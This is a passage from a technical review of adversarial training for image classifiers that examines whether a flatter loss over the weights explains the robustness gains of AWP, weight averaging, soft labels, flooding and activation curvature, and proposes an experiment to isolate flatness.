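This comparison is the clearest sign in the ablations that flatness does not determine robust accuracy. Two networks with similar loss curves can differ widely in robust accuracy, depending on what flattening the loss made worse.

### Whether flatness explains the gain

The steady effect of $\gamma$ on the gap is better evidence of causation than a correlation between unrelated training methods, because the researchers changed one setting, and flatness and the gap moved together as predicted. But $\gamma$ also changes how well the network fits its training images, and it may affect the gap mainly through that.

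Figures from Stutz and colleagues give a rough breakdown of how AWP narrows the robust generalization gap. At the last epoch, their baseline misclassified 10.7% of attacked training images and 62.8% of attacked test images. With AWP, the errors were 43.1% and 54.3%. The gap shrank by 40.9 percentage points, from 52.1 to 11.2. Higher training error accounted for 32.4 points of that reduction, and lower test error for the other 8.5.

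AWP may therefore limit fitting in general, with flatness as one of its effects. Wu and colleagues also found that the deeper layers of networks trained with AWP have smaller weights, distributed more symmetrically around zero.

AWP's networks do not stand out on worst-case flatness, although they should if AWP worked by lowering the worst-case rise in the loss. Seven of the other 18 methods in Stutz and colleagues' main comparison score lower (flatter) than AWP on this measure, and two of them score far lower.

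| Method | Worst-case flatness | Robust test error, last epoch | Robust test error, early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAugment | 0.69 | 54.0% | 53.5% |
| Label noise | 0.93 | 56.2% | 55.5% |
| AWP | 2.68 | 54.3% | 53.6% |
| Baseline | 6.48 | 62.8% | 54.6% |

AutoAugment, which only distorts the training images, gave a worst-case flatness value about a quarter of AWP's and almost the same robustness. AWP ranks somewhat better on average-case flatness, at 0.35, although it does not target the average. The worst-case measure varies by more than a point between training runs and depends on the neighbourhood size, so AWP's exact rank means little. However, AutoAugment's lead is too large to dismiss for those reasons.

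If limiting how closely a model fits its training data were enough, other regularizers should help as much as AWP. Wu and colleagues compared several on CIFAR-10, using settings that Rice and colleagues had tuned. The regularizers included cutout, which blanks out part of each image, and mixup, which blends pairs of images.

| Added to standard adversarial training | Best robust accuracy | Last robust accuracy |
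|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 52.79% | 44.44% |
| L1 penalty on weights | 51.95% | 48.76% |
| L2 penalty on weights | 51.60% | 47.37% |
| Cutout | 52.78% | 50.37% |
| Mixup | 52.87% | 49.76% |
| AWP | 55.39% | 54.73% |

All four alternatives reduced the late decline, but none clearly raised the best result. AWP did both, so not every regularizer can replace it. But Stutz and colleagues found that AutoAugment, a strong enough change to the data, matched AWP without perturbing the weights. Neither comparison isolates flatness, because AutoAugment also flattened the loss.

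Kim and colleagues' 1,344 models include many pairs that differ only in whether training used AWP. Among the better-fitted models, the correlation within these pairs between average-case flatness and the robust generalization gap was 0.14, so the flatter model had the smaller gap in about 57% of pairs. If flatness had a strong causal effect, the result should be more consistent, although measuring flatness on training images may have obscured the effect.

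### Perturbing only the well-fitted examples

Two papers from 2022 give the most developed alternative explanation. In one of them, *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training*, Yu, Han and colleagues trained a PreAct ResNet-18 with AWP at perturbation sizes from one-eighth to eight times the usual value. Small perturbations raised the best robust accuracy somewhat, and large ones lowered it considerably. They concluded that AWP helps mainly by suppressing robust overfitting, and that a network forced to withstand large weight changes has less capacity left to withstand attacks on images.

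They then computed the weight perturbation from only some of the training examples, chosen by their adversarial loss. Using only examples with a small loss eliminated robust overfitting. Using only examples with a large loss did not stop it and made the network less robust. On this account, AWP works because it keeps the network from memorizing adversarial examples whose loss is already small.

Their own method, robust weight perturbation, follows from this result. It builds $v$ from examples whose loss is at most a threshold $c$:

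$$v\leftarrow v+\nabla_v\,\frac1n\sum_{i:\ \ell_i\le c}\ell\big(f_{w+v}(x_i'),y_i\big).$$

The method rescales $v$ to the permitted size after each step. It takes up to ten steps and stops early if no example has a loss below the threshold. A threshold of zero gives standard adversarial training, and an infinite threshold gives AWP. The CIFAR-10 experiments used a threshold of 1.7, which corresponds to a probability of 18% for the right class. Early in training, most examples have a higher loss than that, so the method does not perturb the weights.

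On CIFAR-10, the method reached 58.55% accuracy under PGD-20 at its best checkpoint, compared with 55.54% for AWP in the same experiments. On CIFAR-100, the difference was only 0.3 points. On a wide residual network, the method's lead over AWP was 4.3 points under PGD-20 but 0.8 points under the stronger Carlini–Wagner attack, which maximizes a different loss.

#### Removing examples instead of perturbing weights

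Yu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*, tested the role of easy examples without perturbing the weights. Robust overfitting disappeared when they removed training examples with a small adversarial loss, but remained when they removed examples with a large loss from epoch 100 onwards. Most of the harm came from examples that were hard at first but became easy after the learning rate fell. They contrast these results with earlier work by Dong and colleagues, who attributed robust overfitting to examples with a large loss.

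Discarding data is wasteful, so they kept the easy examples and raised the loss on them in one of two ways. If an example's loss is below 1.5, the first method scales it up to 1.5, which amounts to a higher learning rate for that example. The second method perturbs the weights to raise the loss on the easy examples. The table gives robust accuracy in percent for a PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

| Method | PGD-20, best | PGD-20, last | AutoAttack, best | AutoAttack, last |
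|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 52.29 | 44.43 | 47.99 | 42.08 |
| AWP | 55.54 | 54.64 | 49.94 | 49.69 |
| Loss scaling on easy examples | 56.90 | 56.87 | 28.12 | 26.93 |
| Weight perturbation on easy examples | 58.48 | 57.65 | 50.70 | 50.32 |

Loss scaling performs very well under PGD but very poorly under AutoAttack. Yu and colleagues attribute this to a known weakness of rescaled losses against attacks that change the scale of the logits, and they intended the variant only as a test of their explanation. The poor AutoAttack result still weakens that test, because stopping the late decline did not produce a robust network. The weight-based variant beats AWP under both attacks, but its lead falls from 2.9 points under PGD-20 to 0.8 under AutoAttack.

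A reversed experiment supports their account. They subtracted the weight perturbation instead of adding it, which lowers the loss of the easy examples. Overfitting continued and robustness got worse.

Measurements of the trained network are also consistent with the idea that the method limits how closely a network fits its training data. *Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting* (2022) tracked a ResNet-18 trained with the weight-based variant. At epoch 200, the network's average probability for the correct class on its training data was still only about 0.4, and only 20% of training examples had a loss below 0.5.

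These experiments do not rule out flatness as the explanation. Removing or perturbing easy examples may also flatten the loss, and neither of the two 2022 papers measures whether it does. But if flatness in general were responsible, perturbing the weights to raise the loss of hard examples should also have helped. The results suggest that the benefit depends on which examples the network stops fitting.

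Reduced overfitting could also explain why AWP improves the best checkpoint as well as the last one. Under standard training, robustness peaks just after the first learning-rate cut, so early stopping discards the rest of the schedule. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, robustness under their method kept rising as training went on. A network that does not overfit can benefit from the later epochs, whether or not its loss is flat.

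AWP adds only a small benefit beyond early stopping in standard adversarial training. Under AutoAttack, it improved the best or early-stopped checkpoint by 1.0 point in Stutz et al., 1.4 points in Wu et al. and 2.0 points in Yu et al.

### AWP in current work

The most robust published models no longer depend on AWP. In April 2026, the leading CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench had a robust accuracy of 73.71%. The two entries from the AWP paper ranked 33rd, with 60.04%, and 56th, with 56.17%.

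The leading model comes from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They trained a very large network on 300 million synthetic images, using TRADES, label smoothing, weight averaging and weight decay. They do not list AWP among their methods.

Much of the lead reflects scale, but data matters even when the architecture is the same. A WRN-28-10 trained with 20 million synthetic images reaches 67.31% on the leaderboard, about 7 points more than the AWP entry with that architecture and 500,000 extra images. A network is less likely to memorize any one of so many different images, and AWP helped mainly by limiting such overfitting. That would explain why developers leave AWP out, though it might still help.

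AWP remains more visible where training data is limited. RobustBench's CIFAR-100 leaderboard lists Learnable Boundary Guided Adversarial Training with AWP at 31.20% robust accuracy. The best entry for the same method and architecture without the AWP label has 29.33%. Other entries may use AWP without saying so.

Recent papers also use AWP as a component or a point of reference. *SAFE* (2026) adds AWP to federated learning for brain–computer interfaces. Each participant trains on private data and shares only model updates. *GRAPE* (2026) borrows the idea of stabilizing training in weight space and also lets the network grow as it trains. *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026), on fine-tuning models that handle images and text, describes flatness as strongly correlated with robust generalization. Kim and colleagues' results do not support that claim in general.

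*Compression Aware Certified Training* (2025) uses AWP to prepare networks for quantization, which stores weights at lower precision and so changes each of them slightly. Rounding has no useful gradient, so the method trains against adversarial weight changes as a differentiable substitute. This use of AWP does not depend on the flatness hypothesis, because the weights will change after training and tolerance to those changes is useful in itself.

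## Other interventions that change flatness

AWP, the trace penalty and Entropy-SGD all aim to flatten the adversarial loss. Researchers have also credited flatness for the success of methods with other aims, such as averaging the weights, softening the training labels and reshaping the activation function. These methods make networks more robust, but the evidence that they flatten the loss is much weaker: a few measurements for weight averaging, one plot for soft labels and, for activation functions, measurements on networks trained without adversarial examples.

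### Weight averaging

Weight averaging keeps a separate running average of the weights for use at test time and does not change training. With a decay rate of $\tau=0.995$, the weights from 200 updates ago still count 37% as much as the newest ones.

The usual argument for flatness is geometric. Each update uses a small batch, so the weights keep jumping from one side of a valley to the other, and their average should lie nearer the middle. In the simplest valley, however, being nearer the middle does not make the loss flatter on average. Suppose the valley is a parabola with curvature $a$, the weight is a distance $d$ from the bottom, and the test changes are $+r$ and $-r$. The mean rise and the largest rise in the loss are

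$$\text{mean: }\tfrac a2r^2,\qquad \text{largest: }\tfrac a2r^2+a\,d\,r.$$

Averaging reduces $d$, which lowers the loss and its largest rise but leaves the mean rise unchanged. The mean rise falls only if the valley has a different shape, such as a flat floor between steep walls.

*Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (Gowal, Qin et al., 2020) brought weight averaging to adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, averaging raised robust accuracy by 1.41 points, or by 0.73 points when training also used extra unlabelled images. The averaged network stayed near its peak for about 25 epochs, so the exact stopping time mattered less. It also reached about 50% accuracy against a 40-step PGD attack early in training. This suggests that averaging removes the noise that a high learning rate adds to the weights, much as a learning-rate cut does, which is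 a simpler explanation than flatness.

Stutz and colleagues took this gain as a sign that flatness might help, but by their average-case measure, their averaged network was no flatter than the baseline at the last epoch. Measuring at the last epoch may have hidden an effect of averaging. By then, three cuts had reduced the learning rate to a thousandth of its original value, so the weights were probably moving very little and their average was close to the current weights. Averaging should matter more at the best checkpoint, but they tabulated no flatness values for it.

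*Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (2021) proposes that weight averaging works better when robust overfitting is milder. If so, weight averaging helps in a different way from AWP, which helps mainly by reducing that overfitting.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Overfitting may be mitigated by properly learned smoothening*, combined weight averaging with distillation, in which a network learns to match the output probabilities of another network, its teacher. They used two teachers, one trained on clean images and one trained adversarially, and added a loss term for each to the usual adversarial loss. Across several datasets, attacks and training methods, they report gains of 0.22 to 2.03 points in robust accuracy and 3.72 to 6.68 points in clean accuracy. These gains come from averaging and distillation together, so they cannot be credited to averaging alone. The published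 code page illustrates a flatter loss over the inputs, not over the weights.

#### The path between averaged and current weights

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, measured the loss between the averaged weights and the current ones to study catastrophic overfitting, the sudden collapse in robustness that can occur when training uses a one-step attack. Pan trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and saved both sets of weights every 100 batches. Within one interval, the current network's accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 44% to 11%, while its accuracy on clean images rose from 73% to 80%. The averaged network stayed at 44–46% under PGD-10.

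Pan then repeated the attacks at points along a straight line from the averaged weights to the current ones. The training loss, which uses the one-step attack, varied by at most 7.5%. After the collapse, the network lost 69–77% of its robustness to PGD-10 along the same path, mostly in the second half. The averaged weights therefore lay on a fairly level part of this path, as the geometric argument predicts. But one line is little evidence about the millions of other directions, and multi-step training may behave differently. Flatness measurements can also mislead, because a direction can be flat for the loss under a weak attack and very steep for robustness under a stronger one.

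Replacing the current weights with their average can even save a run from collapse. Pan did this at epoch 18, before the collapse, in a run with a modified one-step method, and the run ended at 49.99% accuracy under AutoAttack. When the replacement came one epoch too late, the same run ended at 7.94%. The position of the weights clearly mattered, but the replacement changed the network's whole function, not only the flatness around it.

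Anyone who measures the flatness of an averaged network has to recompute its batch normalization statistics first. Pan found that with the old statistics, an averaged network does no better than chance. Such a network would look flat because changing its weights could hardly make it worse.

For multi-step training, Pan reports AutoAttack accuracies of 44.33% without averaging and 50.49% with it. This gap of more than 6 points is far larger than the gain Gowal and colleagues found. The baseline seems unusually weak, since other studies report 48–49% for the best checkpoint of a similar ResNet-18 and 42–43% for the last one. Much of the gap may therefore reflect robust overfitting in the baseline.

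### Annealed soft labels

Wu, Wang and Chen (2023), in *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training*, use the averaged network as a teacher for the network still in training. Ordinary labels put all the probability on one class. Their method gives some of it to other classes that the image resembles, in three steps:

1. Divide the averaged network's logits for the clean image by a temperature above 1, which makes its probabilities $P_t$ less extreme.
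2. Choose a mixing weight $\lambda_i$. It equals a preset $\lambda$ minus the amount by which the teacher's favourite class beats the correct one, with a minimum of zero.
3. Mix the teacher's probabilities with the ordinary label $y_i$:

$$P=\lambda_iP_t+(1-\lambda_i)\,y_i.$$

Suppose the image shows a dog, $\lambda$ is 0.8, and the teacher gives 50% to "cat" and 30% to "dog". The mixing weight drops to 0.6, and the new label gives 58% to "dog" and 30% to "cat". The second step always gives the correct class the highest probability. On CIFAR-10, the temperature falls from 2.5 to 2 during training and $\lambda$ rises from 0.7 to 0.95, so the labels rely more on the teacher as it improves.

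The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack, in percent, at the best checkpoint on held-out data.

| Added to adversarial training | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, WRN-34-10 | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48.81 | 52.12 | 24.95 |
| Weight averaging | 49.93 | 53.97 | 26.27 |
| Soft labels | 50.38 | 53.25 | 26.87 |
| Weight averaging and AWP | 50.72 | 55.01 | 27.36 |
| Weight averaging and soft labels | 50.85 | 54.10 | 27.51 |
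| All three | 51.18 | 55.26 | 28.50 |

Soft labels alone raised robust accuracy by 1.57 points on CIFAR-10 with the smaller network and barely changed clean accuracy. They also reduced the decline after the best checkpoint from 5.6 points to 3.2. Averaging and soft labels together added 2.04 points, less than the 2.69-point sum of their separate gains. A shared mechanism would explain this overlap, but that mechanism could be reduced overfitting just as well as flatness.

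The claim that soft labels flatten the loss is based on one plot. Wu, Wang and Chen moved the weights of two CIFAR-10 networks along a random direction, attacked the test images again at each step, and found a flatter loss curve for the network trained with soft labels. That network's loss was also higher on average, because it had learned to give less extreme probabilities. The flatter curve may therefore reflect lower confidence, as with label smoothing in Stutz and colleagues' experiments.

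### A floor under the training loss and random weight changes

Li and Yu (2022), in *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization*, justify a blunter method by the belief that flat minima generalize better. The method, called flooding, replaces the training loss $R$ with

$$|R-b|+b.$$

Flooding reverses the sign of the gradient when the loss drops below a chosen level $b$, which pushes the loss back up. In one-step adversarial training on CIFAR-10, flooding raised AutoAttack accuracy from 44.3% to 45.8% and lowered clean accuracy from 79.4% to 78.9%. Flooding directly limits how closely the network fits its training data, so flatness is not needed to explain the gain.

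*Randomized Adversarial Training via Taylor Expansion* (2023) instead trains networks to tolerate random changes to their weights. To save computation, it approximates the effect of these changes with the first and second derivatives of the loss. The paper reports gains in robust and clean accuracy on several datasets and architectures. Random weight changes hardly helped in the earlier AWP experiments, so how a method applies them seems to matter.

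### Activation curvature

The nearest thing to a dose-response test comes from Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*. They varied how sharply the activation function $\sigma$ bends, measured by the largest value of its second derivative. They used three families of functions, each with a setting $\alpha$:

$$\sigma_0(x)=\frac1\alpha\ln(1+e^{\alpha x}),\qquad \sigma_1(x)=\frac{x}{1+e^{-\alpha x}},\qquad \sigma_2(x)=x\,\sigma_1'(x).$$

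The maximum curvature is $\alpha/4$, $\alpha/2$ and $\alpha$ respectively. As $\alpha$ grows, all three functions approach ReLU, whose kink at zero has infinite curvature.

One ResNet-18 was trained on CIFAR-10 for each whole value of $\alpha$ from 1 to 50 in each of the three families. The families gave different results at the same $\alpha$ but nearly the same robust accuracy at the same maximum curvature, for curvatures up to about 15. Robustness rose with maximum curvature, peaked at a curvature between 4 and 10, and then fell. The peak was in the same range with two other training methods, with a wide residual network, and with CIFAR-100.

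The next table compares the best family with standard activation functions, under the same training method.

| Activation function | Maximum curvature | AutoAttack accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | infinite | 51.37% | 85.23% |
| ELU | 1.0 | 43.11% | 78.39% |
| GELU | 0.80 | 51.69% | 84.88% |
| Swish | 0.5 | 48.08% | 82.53% |
| Tuned $\sigma_1$ | 7.0 | 54.79% | 87.24% |

Maximum curvature does not fully explain the differences in robustness, since ELU and GELU have similar values but differ by more than 8 points. Swish (also called SiLU) is 3.3 points below ReLU here, but it did better than ReLU in earlier work, by 0.8 to 1.1 points in Gowal and colleagues' experiments and slightly in the early-stopped runs of Stutz and colleagues. The effect of an activation function therefore depends on the rest of the training setup.

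#### Flatness or difficulty in learning

Yu, Su and Zhu explain the peak by arguing that an activation function with curvature below 4 is too close to linear for the network to learn complex patterns, while curvature above 10 sharpens the loss and harms robust generalization.

To support this, they measured the root mean square of the Hessian's diagonal entries, so that positive and negative entries could not cancel. The measure was lowest at curvatures between 4 and 10 and rose on both sides. This range matches the peak in robustness well, but the measurements came from networks trained on clean images. Nobody measured the flatness of the adversarial loss in the networks that produced the robustness curve.

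Their theory gives another reason for caution. For a weight $\theta$ in a network with output $f$, target $y$ and squared error, the diagonal entry is

$$\Big(\frac{\partial f}{\partial\theta}\Big)^2+(f-y)\,\frac{\partial^2f}{\partial\theta^2}.$$

The activation's curvature appears only in the second term, which shrinks as the error $f-y$ approaches zero. The curvature should therefore matter least in networks that fit their data well, as ordinarily trained networks usually do.

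The rescaling objection also applies. Each function in these families satisfies $\sigma_\alpha(x)=\sigma_{\alpha=1}(\alpha x)/\alpha$, so in a two-layer network

$$W_2\,\sigma_\alpha(W_1x)=\frac{W_2}{\alpha}\,\sigma_{\alpha=1}(\alpha W_1x).$$

Networks with different values of $\alpha$ can thus compute the same function if their weights are rescaled, but their Hessians differ, so part of the rise and fall in the measure may reflect the scale of the weights. A low $\alpha$ makes complex functions harder to reach from the usual starting weights, especially when weight decay keeps the weights small, but the identity means that it does not strictly limit what the network can represent.

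Difficulty in learning is still the better explanation for the lower end, because clean accuracy also fell there in ordinary training. Yu, Su and Zhu describe no such fall above 10, so sharpness is a more plausible explanation there. But smoother activation functions may also help the training attack find harder adversarial examples, as Xie and colleagues suggest and Gowal and colleagues discuss. Losing that help as the functions approach ReLU could cause the same decline, even if flatness in weight space plays no role.

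### What each intervention changed

| Intervention | Flatness of the adversarial loss over the weights | Robustness at the best checkpoint | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight averaging | No flatter on average at the last epoch | Up by about 0.7 to 2 points in most comparisons | Less noise in the weights, less dependence on stopping time |
| Two teachers with weight averaging | Unknown, because the picture shows the loss over inputs | Up by 0.2 to 2.0 points | Training targets, information from two other networks |
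| Annealed soft labels | Flatter in one plot | Up by 0.9 to 1.9 points | Labels, confidence, fit to the training data |
| Flooding | Argued from earlier work | Up by 1.5 points in one-step training (checkpoint not stated) | Fit to the training data |
| Activation curvature | Measured only on clean images, in other networks | Up by as much as 3.4 points over ReLU (checkpoint not stated) | Ease of learning, scale of the weights, strength of the training attack |

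No intervention in the table shows both a measured fall in average-case or worst-case sharpness and a gain at the best checkpoint without some other important change. A measured fall alone would not be enough, since AutoAugment produced one by changing the training data.

The shape of the loss over the inputs is another confounder. Li and Spratling (2022) traced robust overfitting to the part of training that lowers the loss on clean images, and reduced the overfitting by penalizing the gradients of the loss. A method could therefore improve robustness by changing the input landscape, and flatten the weight landscape only as a by-product.

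Recent papers often use "flat" without separating these possibilities. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) credits its gain partly to a flatter loss around the input. Liu et al. (2025), in *AdaGAT*, treat a flatter plot as a sign of better robustness. Neither paper tests whether a flatter loss in weight space makes robustness carry over to new images.

### An experiment that would isolate flatness

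A better test would vary flatness directly and keep the data, the training fit and the network's confidence the same. AWP's objective suggests how to do this. It adds the worst-case rise in the loss to the loss itself, so a researcher could multiply that rise by a constant $c$:

$$\min_w\ \Big|\rho(w)-b\Big|+b+c\Big[\max_v\rho(w+v)-\rho(w)\Big].$$

Here $b$ is a floor under the training loss, as in flooding. Without the floor, $c=0$ gives plain adversarial training and $c=1$ gives AWP. A small negative $c$ would sharpen the loss, which matters because a real causal effect should work in both directions. The experiment could then run as follows:

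1. Train networks with several values of $c$. For each random seed, give them the same initial weights, image order, augmentation, attack and learning-rate schedule.
2. Set $b$ high enough for every network to reach it, and check that robust training accuracy is also the same.
3. Divide each network's logits by a constant so that all the networks have the same average confidence. This changes no predictions.
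4. Measure average-case and worst-case flatness, with new attacks after each weight change, to confirm that $c$ changed them.
5. Choose each network's best checkpoint on held-out images, and compare AutoAttack accuracy on the full test set.

The floor belongs in the training objective because selecting networks with similar training accuracy after training could bias the comparison. A network that reached that accuracy despite strong flattening may differ from the others in ways that also affect its test robustness. When training accuracy is equal, a smaller robust generalization gap means higher robust test accuracy, so one experiment would test whether flatness causes either.

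A few runs would be enough. Pan reports a standard deviation of 0.20 points in AutoAttack accuracy over four CIFAR-10 runs. If the variation is similar, five independent runs for each value of $c$ would estimate the difference in accuracy between two values of $c$ with a standard error of about 0.13 points. This standard error includes variation between runs but not variation from the choice of test images.

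Choosing a flatness measure is harder. A score that depends on how the network stores its weights is unsuitable, for the reasons Opazo gave. With three or more classes, adjusting the penalty's strength generally does not fix the problem. In five further pairs of runs, Opazo kept one network's score about 100 times higher than the other's without changing what the network computed, and both networks in each pair began to generalize at the same time. An experiment that changed only such a score would not have changed flatness in any useful sense.

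No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to meet these conditions. The activation study varies its intervention in small steps but does not hold training fit or confidence fixed. Yoo and Yoon measured flatness numerically and, in most experiments, averaged results over three networks per setting, but they changed the training images, and one of their measures also depends on the loss value. The grokking experiments that Opazo re-examined intervene directly on a flatness score, but they use ordinary rather than adversarial training.

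The proposed experiment could also be inconclusive. If flattening the loss always makes a network fit its training data less closely, the floor would have to be high, and the networks might differ too little in flatness to reveal an effect. A null result would count against the hypothesis only if measured flatness had changed by at least as much as it does between plain adversarial training and AWP.
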